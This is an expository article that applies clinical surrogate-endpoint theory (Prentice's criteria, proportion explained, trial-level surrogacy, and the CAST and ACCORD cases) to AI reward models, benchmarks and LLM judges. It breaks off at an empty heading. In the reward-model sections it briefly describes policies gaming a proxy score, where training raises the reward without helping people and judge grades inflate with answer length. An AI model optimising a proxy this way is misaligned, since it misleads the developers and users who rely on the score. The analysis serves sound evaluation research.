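# Surrogate endpoint criteria applied to AI reward models and benchmarks

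## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and their counterparts in AI

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that patients care about. Blood pressure is the standard example. Doctors treat high blood pressure partly to prevent strokes, but a trial that counts strokes needs many patients and years of follow-up, while a trial that measures blood pressure can be smaller and finish sooner. AI developers rely on similar measures. They want language models that people find useful, but observing usefulness is slow and expensive, so they train and choose models using cheap automatic scores. Medical statisticians have studied since the 1980s when researchers can trust a surrogate, and much of their work is relevant to these scores.

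### Why researchers use surrogates

A clinical outcome directly measures how patients feel and function, or how long they live. Such outcomes can take a long time to appear. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, about 13 years pass before 20% of patients have died, but only about 6 years before 20% have either died or had a recurrence. Buyse, Saad and colleagues conclude in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) that a trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths might report in half the time. Other outcomes, such as strokes, can be so rare that only a very large trial will record enough of them to compare. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that many things besides the drug affect survival, which dilutes the drug's apparent effect and raises the number of patients a trial needs.

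Surrogates can also save money. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), each extra year of a trial can cost a drug company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because it shortens the period in which only that company may sell the drug. Surrogates are therefore common. Between 2010 and 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of one, according to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

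AI developers use surrogates for much the same reasons. User satisfaction, expert judgement and business results are expensive to measure, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes how teams fall back on cheap automatic grades instead. Developers also can't test a system on every input and in every setting where people will use it, so a sample of tasks has to stand in for the rest, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Finally, training a model by trial and error requires scores for far more outputs than people could read.

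Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, use Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and T for the final outcome that matters to patients. More generally, Z is the intervention, meaning whatever researchers change and compare, such as a drug against a placebo or a new version of a model against the old one. S is the measure they use in place of the true outcome, and T is what the decision is meant to improve.

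### Correlation and surrogacy

A surrogate is usually first proposed because patients with a better S tend to have a better T. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all patients have severe disease, which raises the level of some protein in the blood, and 40% of patients with severe disease die, compared with 10% of those with mild disease. Three drugs each reduce the number of patients with high protein from 500 in 1,000 to 200. Drug A does so by turning severe disease into mild disease. Drug B clears the protein from the blood but doesn't affect the disease. Drug C does the same as drug B, but also damages the heart and kills 40 patients who would otherwise have lived.

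| 1,000 patients on | Patients with high protein | Deaths among them | Deaths among the others | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) | 250 |
| Drug A | 200 | 80 (40%) | 80 (10%) | 160 |
| Drug B | 200 | 80 (40%) | 170 (21%) | 250 |
| Drug C | 200 | 88 (44%) | 202 (25%) | 290 |

In every row, patients with high protein die more often than the others, so S correlates with T among untreated patients and among patients on each drug. A researcher who knew only the top row would forecast 160 deaths for any drug that reduced the number of high-protein patients to 200. That forecast is right for drug A, but drug C increases deaths when the forecast is that they will fall. All three drugs have the same effect on S, so a doctor cannot use S to choose among them.

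A stronger correlation would not have helped. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) considers a trial in which S predicts T without error inside each arm. For example, T, a harm, might equal S for every untreated patient and 1.5 times S for every treated one. If the drug lowers the average S from 10 to 8, the average T rises from 10 to 12. The correlation is perfect in each arm, but treatment changes the slope of the line relating S to T. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets had already made the general point in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), with a phrase the field still repeats, "a correlate does not a surrogate make".

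Real drugs have behaved like drug C. Combined hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. A randomised trial found more cardiac events among the women who took it. Statins, a different class of drug, also lower cholesterol, but they prevent heart attacks. A surrogate that is valid for one class of interventions may thus fail for another, usually because of effects that the surrogate does not measure, as the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* also warns.

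Statisticians therefore assess surrogacy at two levels. Unit-level surrogacy holds when S accounts for how the intervention changes T in the individual patients inside one trial (or, in AI, in individual outputs or users). Medical researchers often accept a strong association between S and T across patients, a weaker condition that they call individual-level surrogacy. Trial-level surrogacy holds when the effect on S predicts the effect on T across many trials, each of which supplies one effect on S and one on T. Regulators need trial-level surrogacy when a new drug has data on S only.

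Breast cancer clearly illustrates the difference between a patient-level association and trial-level surrogacy. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue samples taken at surgery contain no remaining tumour, doctors call this a pathological complete response. A meta-analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, which Buyse and colleagues discuss, found that patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of recurrence, progression or death of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across the trials, a drug's effect on the response rate explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on recurrence, progression or death. Critics replied that 12 trials are few and that the treatments in them differed widely. Both objections are fair and make the 3% estimate uncertain (the confidence interval runs up to 25%), but the patient-level association is still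 not evidence about the effects of drugs.

Neither unit-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that S can account for the whole effect of the intervention within every trial even when the effects on S don't predict the effects on T across trials. He also proves that the effects can match exactly across trials when S fails the unit-level test in every one. This second case could arise if a family of drugs lowered a marker and prevented deaths by separate mechanisms whose effects always increased together with the dose.

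*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline, calls for evidence of both a patient-level and a trial-level association. But a 2024 review cited by the Institute for Progress found that 22 of 37 surrogate markers in trials of chronic diseases other than cancer had no published meta-analysis linking effects on the marker to effects on patients.

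### Reward models, benchmarks and LLM judges

The most consequential surrogate in AI is the reward model. A language model can be regarded as a policy, a rule that produces an output for each input and that training can change. A developer would like to train the policy towards outputs that people prefer, but people cannot rate every output, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings.

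Training starts from preference pairs. For each of many prompts, a person (or sometimes an automatic check or another language model) compares two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual rule for fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer:

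chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score answers that no person has seen. Theorists call this score a proxy reward and contrast it with a "gold" reward, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as one that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. The proxy reward corresponds to the surrogate endpoint S, and the gold reward corresponds to the true endpoint T.

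Developers use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, the system samples N answers to the same prompt, say 16, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy.

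The parallel between medicine and RLHF is loose here, even though both use the same notation. A drug company may choose a molecule because it lowers cholesterol, but it makes only a limited number of such choices. In RLHF, the surrogate is the reward model's score, and it guides every training step. Training therefore favors any change that raises the score, including changes that don't help people.

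A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets developers compare models on equal terms. Some benchmarks test skills such as mathematics or programming, and others test for dangerous behaviour. Scores measure the model's answers and do not account for the people who will use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that a high benchmark score does not imply that a model's users will do better at real tasks.

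An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the outputs of AI systems in place of people. The developer gives it a question, one or more answers and often a list of criteria, and it returns a grade or names the better answer. Developers commonly validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters about single outputs. This agreement is the same kind of correlation as the one between the protein and death. Landesberg and Narayan note that judges frequently give higher grades to longer answers regardless of their quality. If careful answers also tend to be long, the judge's grades will agree quite well with those of human raters until someone instructs the AI system to write at length. The grades will then rise without the answers getting better, as with drug B.

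Companies also use automatic grades to decide which product changes to release. The more direct method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares their outcomes. An offline evaluation replaces the users with stored tasks and a grader. Schultzberg gives the example of a customer support agent. The evaluation measures whether each reply resolves the customer's request correctly, while the true outcome is that the customer needs neither a human agent nor a second contact within seven days. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines a variant in which language models replace the human participants in the A/B test.

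| Use | Intervention (Z) | Surrogate (S) | True outcome (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure trial, for comparison | Drug or placebo | Systolic blood pressure | Stroke |
| RLHF | Policy after or before training | Reward model's score | What people prefer |
| Best-of-N | Top-scoring answer of N, or a single sample | Reward model's score | Quality of the answer for the person who asked |
| Choice of a reward model | One reward model or another | Accuracy on a benchmark for reward models | Quality of the policy that results from training with it |
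| LLM judge | One model, prompt or setting or another | Judge's grade | Ratings by users or experts |
| Offline evaluation of a product | New or old version of the product | Score on stored tasks | What users do, such as not having to ask again |
| Simulated participants | New or old version | Language models' responses | Responses of human participants |
| Capability benchmark | One model or another | Benchmark score | What people achieve with the model |
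| Safety evaluation | Model with or without a safeguard | Rate of harmful behaviour in tests | Harm after release |

Choosing a reward model differs from the other entries in this table because it involves two surrogates. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model earns a point when it scores the correct answer highest. That accuracy is a surrogate for how well the reward model will serve in training, where its score is a surrogate for what people want. Either surrogate can fail. Malik and colleagues, who created the benchmark, caution that the most accurate reward model need not produce the best policy. One reason, given in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that wrongly giving mediocre answers a low score can speed up learning by pushing the policy away from them.

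### Three families of criteria

Medical statisticians have developed three main families of criteria for judging a surrogate. Ross Prentice's criteria, published in 1989, require in essence that once S is known, knowing which treatment the patient received gives no further information about T. Under causal pathway criteria, researchers work out how the intervention affects T and how much of that effect passes through S. Under meta-analytic criteria, they set the mechanism aside and check across many completed trials how well the effects on S predict the effects on T.

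Critics called AI scores poor proxies before anyone applied these criteria to AI. They have often framed the problem as one of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) still argues along those lines, and finds that developers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes the scores are assumed to represent. Researchers began to apply surrogate endpoint theory explicitly to the evaluation of language models in 2025 and 2026. Landesberg and Narayan treated the judge's grade as a surrogate for costly human labels, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applied the idea of surrogate outcomes to medical benchmarks. Persson and colleagues made Prentice's main criterion a formal assumption of their framework. Schultzberg addressed the trial-level question,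 treating each product change as the equivalent of one clinical trial.

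## Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack, and Prentice's criteria

In April 1989, the same year Prentice's criteria appeared, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute stopped part of a large trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats because patients on two of the drugs were dying at a higher rate than patients on placebo. The two drugs had reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate endpoint, as doctors expected.

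### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The beats often cause no symptoms, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes them as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) notes that in earlier studies frequent extra beats predicted death independently of how well the left ventricle pumped, which suggested that they were not merely a sign of a weak heart. It was therefore reasonable to hope that suppressing the beats with a drug would prevent sudden deaths.

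The FDA had already approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them in April 1989. But nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats made patients live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients had to have at least six extra beats an hour and a left ventricle that pumped out no more than 55% of its blood at each beat (40% if the heart attack was 90 or more days in the past). Before randomisation, doctors openly gave them a study drug during a run-in period and measured the response. Patients could continue only if they tolerated a drug, their extra beats fell by at least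 80%, and their runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the run-in by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 (75%) had responded and been randomly assigned to a drug or placebo.

This design favoured the drugs, since every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired change in S. But after an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) describes the same totals as deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests combined, which is probably more exact.

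Arrhythmia caused about two-thirds of the deaths, so the drugs that suppressed minor arrhythmias had apparently provoked fatal ones. Maloney suggests that such a drug may turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rapid rhythm, or make the heart more vulnerable when its blood supply fails, but the trial did not establish the mechanism. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, then stopped that comparison too, partly because of an excess of cardiac deaths in patients' first two weeks on the drug (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

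Judging drugs by how well they suppress extra beats could also have led doctors to undervalue a helpful drug. Beta blockers, a different class of drug, improve survival after a heart attack, and Maloney notes that they apparently don't rely on suppressing extra beats to do so. A researcher who used only this surrogate might have preferred flecainide to a beta blocker.

### Prentice's definition and the four conditions

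Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines an endpoint S as a surrogate for the true endpoint T if a test of the null hypothesis for S is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for T. The null hypothesis is usually the assumption that the treatment has no effect, and researchers reject it if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. The definition concerns whether the treatment affects T, not how large the effect is. Prentice chose this qualitative link because he thought researchers could apply it much more readily than a quantitative one.

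Under this definition, a surrogate is also specific to the treatments being compared. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs.

Checking the definition directly would take many trials, each with a test on S and a test on T. Prentice derived conditions that researchers can examine within a single trial. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) states them as four criteria, where P(T | Z) is the distribution of T among patients who received a given treatment Z.

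1. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the true outcome.
2. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): among patients with the same S, the treatment gives no further information about T.

The fourth condition does most of the work. To see why, let T = 1 mean that a patient dies, S = 1 that frequent extra beats persist, and Z = 1 that the patient takes the drug. The risk of death in either arm is an average over patients with and without extra beats:

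P(T=1 | Z) = P(T=1 | S=1, Z) × P(S=1 | Z) + P(T=1 | S=0, Z) × P(S=0 | Z)

Under the fourth condition, the risk at a given S is the same in both arms, so Z drops out of the first factor in each product:

P(T=1 | Z) = P(T=1 | S=1) × P(S=1 | Z) + P(T=1 | S=0) × P(S=0 | Z)

If the drug has no effect on S, then P(S | Z) = P(S), Z drops out of the right-hand side, and the risk of death is the same in both arms. Any drug that affects T must therefore also affect S.

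The converse also holds when S has only two values. Subtracting the placebo arm's equation from the drug arm's gives:

effect on T = [P(T=1 | S=1) − P(T=1 | S=0)] × [P(S=1 | Z=1) − P(S=1 | Z=0)]

The first bracket is the added risk of death associated with extra beats, which is nonzero under the third condition. The second bracket is the drug's effect on S. If both are nonzero, so is their product, so an effect on S guarantees an effect on T. The equation also determines the direction of the effect. If patients with extra beats die more often, a drug that reduces extra beats must reduce deaths, and the surrogate paradox (S improves while T gets worse) cannot occur. In CAST the drugs reduced extra beats but deaths rose, so the fourth condition must have failed, at least for a surrogate that records only whether the beats persist.

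A surrogate with more than two values needs an additional assumption. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial trial with 500 patients per arm and three levels of S, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome T = 1, regardless of treatment. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to both of the others, changing the numbers at the three levels from 50, 300 and 150 to 150, 100 and 250. All the conditions on S hold, including the fourth, but the treatment has no effect on T, since 280 patients in each arm have the outcome. Prentice had anticipated such cases and excluded treatments whose effects on S exactly cancel out. He thought this restriction would usually be harmless but that researchers would have to justify it.

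### A drug that passes and a drug that fails

In the following example, the death rates on placebo and on the second drug match those in CAST, and the other numbers are invented. Both drugs reduce the number of patients with frequent extra beats from 800 to 200 of every 1,000 patients.

| 1,000 patients on | Patients with frequent extra beats | Deaths among them | Patients without | Deaths among them | All deaths |
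|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 800 | 32 (4%) | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 35 |
| Drug that passes | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 12 (1.5%) | 20 |
| Drug that fails | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 63 (7.9%) | 83 |

To check the fourth condition, a researcher compares the percentages down each column. On the drug that passes, 4% of patients with extra beats die, as do 1.5% of those without, the same rates as on placebo. The drug saves lives only by moving patients from the riskier group to the safer one. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying 2.5 percentage points of extra risk by a 60-point fall in S gives a 1.5-point fall in deaths, from 3.5% to 2%.

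Among patients taking the drug that fails, those with extra beats are still more likely to die than those without, but the drug raises the risk for both groups. A patient whose extra beats have disappeared on the drug is more likely to die than a placebo patient who still has them. This drug also meets conditions one to three, because they require only that the rates differ.

Chance alone will make the percentages differ somewhat in real data, so researchers need a statistical model. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) proposes a two-step test. The researcher first checks whether the treatment's effect on T varies with the level of S. If it does, the fourth condition has failed. If there is no sign of this, the researcher fits a model in which S and Z both predict T, and checks whether Z still has an effect. If it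 does, that is strong evidence against the surrogate.

Denes and colleagues report something close to the first of these checks for CAST. Among patients on encainide or flecainide, deaths and cardiac arrests were more common in those with more frequent extra beats, but they found no such relation among patients on placebo. The counts appear to come from before treatment, so this is only a hint about the fourth condition. The lack of a relation on placebo also raises doubts about the third condition in this highly selected group.

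### Difficulties in testing the fourth condition

Failing the test can rule a surrogate out, but passing it is weak evidence in the surrogate's favour. Passing requires finding no remaining effect of Z, and a small trial will often find none because it cannot detect one. A trial with fewer patients is therefore more likely to "validate" its surrogate. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of one cancer trial, mistakenly declares the fourth condition satisfied because the remaining effects of treatment were not statistically significant. Freedman and colleagues allow only the conclusion that such data are "not inconsistent" with the condition.

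The test also needs the data that a surrogate is meant to replace. Researchers must have measured both S and T in the same patients, and the treatment must have had a clear effect on T. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, point out that trials without a significant effect on T cannot contribute, even if S and T were related exactly as they should be. Validating a surrogate is useful only if it can be used in later trials. Prentice thought this was possible for closely related treatments, for example when researchers have validated a surrogate for one mammography programme and want to evaluate another.

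The fourth condition can also fail when S and T share a cause, even if the drug prevents deaths only by changing S. Suppose half of all patients have badly damaged hearts. Without extra beats, 15% of these patients and 1% of the others die, and extra beats add 5 percentage points to both risks. On placebo, all 1,000 patients have extra beats and 130 die, 100 with damaged hearts and 30 without. The drug suppresses the beats only in the 500 patients with healthier hearts, and 105 patients die, 100 with damaged hearts and 5 without. The drug has prevented 25 deaths, all by suppressing extra beats. But the patients who still have extra beats on the drug all have damaged hearts, and 20% of them die, compared with 13% of patients with extra beats on placebo. The fourth condition fails because these two rates differ.

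The reason is that extra beats indicate a damaged heart in patients on the drug, but not in patients on placebo. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) makes the general point that an unmeasured common cause of S and T can make treatment and outcome look related at a given S, even if the treatment has no other route to T. Randomisation does not prevent this, because it balances the two arms as a whole and not the subgroups that form after treatment. There was something similar in CAST, where patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress went on to have about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and were less likely to have a history of heart failure. The remedy is to measure the common causes and compare patients who are alike in them, but this works only for causes that researchers recorded.

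Errors in measuring S can also make a valid surrogate appear to fail. Cholesterol varies a good deal within the same person, so one blood test only approximates a patient's usual level. Freedman and colleagues note that adjusting for such a measurement removes only part of the treatment's effect, even when the fourth condition is true.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Because nobody can prove that the remaining effect is zero, Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the effect S accounts for. Let β be the treatment's effect on T, and β_S its effect on T after adjustment for S. The proportion explained is then:

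PE = (β − β_S) / β = 1 − β_S / β

PE is 1 if adjusting for S removes the whole effect, so that β_S is 0, and PE is 0 if adjusting changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues would accept a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for PE exceeded a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tried the measure on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or placebo for an average of 7.4 years. There were 130 heart attacks or deaths from heart disease on the drug and 168 on placebo. On the scale of log odds (the logarithm of the odds of an event), the drug's effect was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol and −0.131 after it, which makes PE 0.50. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The data were therefore compatible with cholesterol explaining almost none of the drug's effect or all of it, and the interval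 also included values above 1, which make no sense as a proportion.

Intervals this wide are common because β is in the denominator. When the effect on T is small compared with its standard error (a measure of its statistical uncertainty), slight changes in β produce large changes in the ratio. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing how much S explains when it truly explains the whole effect on T. If that effect is two standard errors, roughly the threshold of statistical significance, the chance of showing that S explains at least half of it is at most 39%. At four standard errors the chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that S explains at least three quarters is only 25%. Buyse and Molenberghs question whether anyone needs a surrogate once the effect on T is so well established.

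PE can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 even without statistical noise. In the table above, the drug that fails raises deaths by 4.8 percentage points overall, but by about 6.2 points among patients with the same S. PE is then 1 − 6.2/4.8, or about −0.3, because the drug's apparent benefit through S hides part of its harm. PE exceeds 1 when adjusting for S reverses the direction of the effect. For instance, a drug might prevent more deaths through S than it causes through a side effect, so that it looks beneficial overall but harmful among patients with the same S. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) lists estimates from real data of 1.34 in ovarian cancer and −0.94 in schizophrenia. The estimate for colorectal cancer was between 0 and 1, at 0.51, but its interval ran from −4.97 to 5.99.

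Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues object that PE isn't really a proportion. For normally distributed outcomes, they show that PE combines the association between S and T across patients, the ratio of the two treatment effects, and the ratio of T's spread to S's. A more precise instrument for measuring S could change PE even if S already predicted T perfectly. They prefer to report the association and the treatment effects separately, and to use many trials to estimate how the effects are related. That seems right, although researchers with only one trial cannot follow the advice.

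### The case for a strict standard

Prentice knew that few measures would meet his criteria, and called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogate endpoints. He cited a trial that had changed its participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He still intended the standard to be strict. Tumour shrinkage is useful information about a cancer drug whether or not it meets the fourth condition. But a researcher who treats equal rates of shrinkage under two drugs as evidence of equal survival assumes that neither drug affects survival in any other way, such as through toxic side effects. Prentice thought anyone making this claim should be ready to defend that assumption.

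Prentice's criteria are also useful before there are any data. In his discussion of breast cancer screening, the candidate surrogate is a diagnosis of advanced cancer and the true outcome is death from breast cancer. The fourth condition requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough that women outside it have very little risk of dying, which favours including smaller tumours. The definition must also be narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they went to screening. Working through the condition shows where a surrogate is likely to fail. For the antiarrhythmic drugs, it would have led researchers to ask whether a patient without extra beats was equally safe on flecainide and on placebo.

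*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. This is fair for validating a surrogate, but the fourth condition is more useful for rejecting one. If a large trial shows a clear effect of treatment on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate and for the common causes of surrogate and outcome, that effect is hard to reconcile with a valid surrogate.

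### The data needed to test an AI metric

To apply the test to a reward model's score or another automatic metric, a developer needs outputs from at least two versions of a system, with S and T recorded for each output. T has to come from the people whose judgement or behaviour matters, and raters should not know which version produced an answer or what score it received. The developer then groups answers with similar scores and checks whether, within each group, people rate the new version's answers as highly as the old version's. If answers scoring 8 satisfy 70% of users when they come from the old version but 60% when they come from the new one, the metric fails to capture something that training changed.

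The number of ratings needed may be large. Suppose the new version raises the share of satisfactory answers from 60% to 62%. For this effect to reach four standard errors, people would have to rate about 19,000 independent answers from each version. For a rise from 60% to 65%, about 3,000 would be enough. Starting with versions that differ clearly in quality therefore requires fewer ratings, but the result may not apply to the small changes that developers usually compare. Rather than rely on a non-significant result, the developer would also do better to set in advance the largest remaining difference it could tolerate, say one percentage point, and show that the confidence interval lies within that limit.

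Prompts are the most obvious common cause of S and T, since an easy question tends to produce both a high score and a satisfied user. Developers can give both versions the same prompt, an advantage over doctors, who cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The records should include the prompt, its subject and difficulty, and the kind of user who asked, so that similar cases are compared. If the metric scores the same answer differently on different runs, averaging several runs will reduce the error in S.

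The two versions' scores must also overlap. After heavy training, most of the new version's answers may score higher than almost anything the old version produced, leaving almost no old answers to compare at those scores. The developer would then need intermediate versions from the same training run, with human ratings for each. In special cases, such as best-of-N sampling, a proof can replace this test.

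A metric that passes can still mislead a developer who looks only at its average. For example, answers scoring 1, 2 and 3 might satisfy 10%, 80% and 90% of users, whichever version wrote them, so the fourth condition holds exactly. If the old version always scores 2, and the new version scores 3 on 60% of prompts and 1 on the rest, the average score rises from 2 to 2.2 but the share of satisfied users falls from 80% to 58%. To avoid this error, the developer has to use the human ratings to convert each answer's score into an expected value of T before averaging.

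## Intensive glucose control, and the causal pathway approach

When a surrogate fails Prentice's fourth condition, researchers know there is a problem but not its cause. They can use causal pathway criteria to look for the mechanism behind the failure. Trials of glucose control in diabetes are a good test of this approach because the surrogate had a plausible mechanism, yet doctors who relied on it were wrong about deaths.

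### The ACCORD trial

People with diabetes have too much glucose in their blood, and some of it attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, called HbA1c, reflects a patient's average glucose level over the previous two or three months. Observational studies had linked high HbA1c to heart disease and early death. Hoogwerf, an investigator in the trial described below, recalls that many expected intensive treatment to bring a modest benefit or, at worst, none.

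The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD) compared two treatment strategies, each of which could involve many drugs. The investigators randomly assigned 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to a target HbA1c below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports that the median HbA1c fell within a year from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive arm and to 7.5% in the standard arm. The main outcome, which was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, occurred in 352 patients in the intensive arm and 371 in the standard arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 257 patients in the intensive arm died, compared with 203 in the standard arm, a death rate 22% higher (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).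 The investigators stopped intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

They continued to follow the patients, with everyone now on the standard target. After five years, according to NEJM Clinician, 7.6% of the intensive group had died, compared with 6.4% of the standard group. But Gerstein, Miller and colleagues report in *Long-Term Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering on Cardiovascular Outcomes* that the intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks, with a hazard ratio of 0.82. The same fall in HbA1c was thus associated with a benefit on one outcome and a harm on another. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found no clear difference in deaths from all causes by nine years, but cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more frequent in the intensive group.

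### Other trials of glucose control

Two other large trials reported at about the same time. *Intensive blood glucose control and vascular outcomes*, by Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, describes ADVANCE, which had 11,140 patients. The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) had only 1,791, but *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* (2008) reports the widest gap in HbA1c of the three trials.

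| Trial | HbA1c, intensive and standard | Gap | Hazard ratio, major cardiovascular events | Hazard ratio, death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 6.4% and 7.5% | 1.1 points | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| ADVANCE | 6.5% and 7.3% | 0.8 points | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.06) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) |
| VADT | 6.9% and 8.4% | 1.5 points | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

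All three estimates for cardiovascular events are slightly below 1, which is compatible with a small benefit. The estimates for death show no obvious relation to the gap in HbA1c, although three trials are too few to be sure. *Follow-up of Blood-Pressure Lowering and Glucose Control in Type 2 Diabetes* (2014), which followed ADVANCE participants for longer, found no delayed benefit from glucose control on deaths or disease of the large blood vessels.

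The evidence of benefit is stronger for the small blood vessels, which high glucose damages in the kidneys, eyes and nerves. In ADVANCE, 4.1% of patients in the intensive arm developed new or worsening kidney disease, compared with 5.2% in the standard arm. The earlier United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) enrolled people with newly diagnosed diabetes. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports that intensive treatment also reduced serious small-vessel disease in that trial, but its effect on cardiovascular disease was modest and not statistically significant.

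Even the small-vessel evidence partly rests on surrogates. Most of the kidney benefit in ADVANCE was that fewer patients had large amounts of protein in their urine, an early sign of damage. Kidney failure or death from kidney disease was rare (0.4% against 0.6%), and Patel and colleagues could not rule out chance for that difference. They also found no effect on eye disease. HbA1c is therefore a fair surrogate for early kidney damage but a poor one for survival over a few years. It may be a better surrogate for survival over decades in people treated early. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* notes that the later follow-up of UKPDS found fewer large-vessel events in the intensive group.

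### Explanations for the deaths in ACCORD

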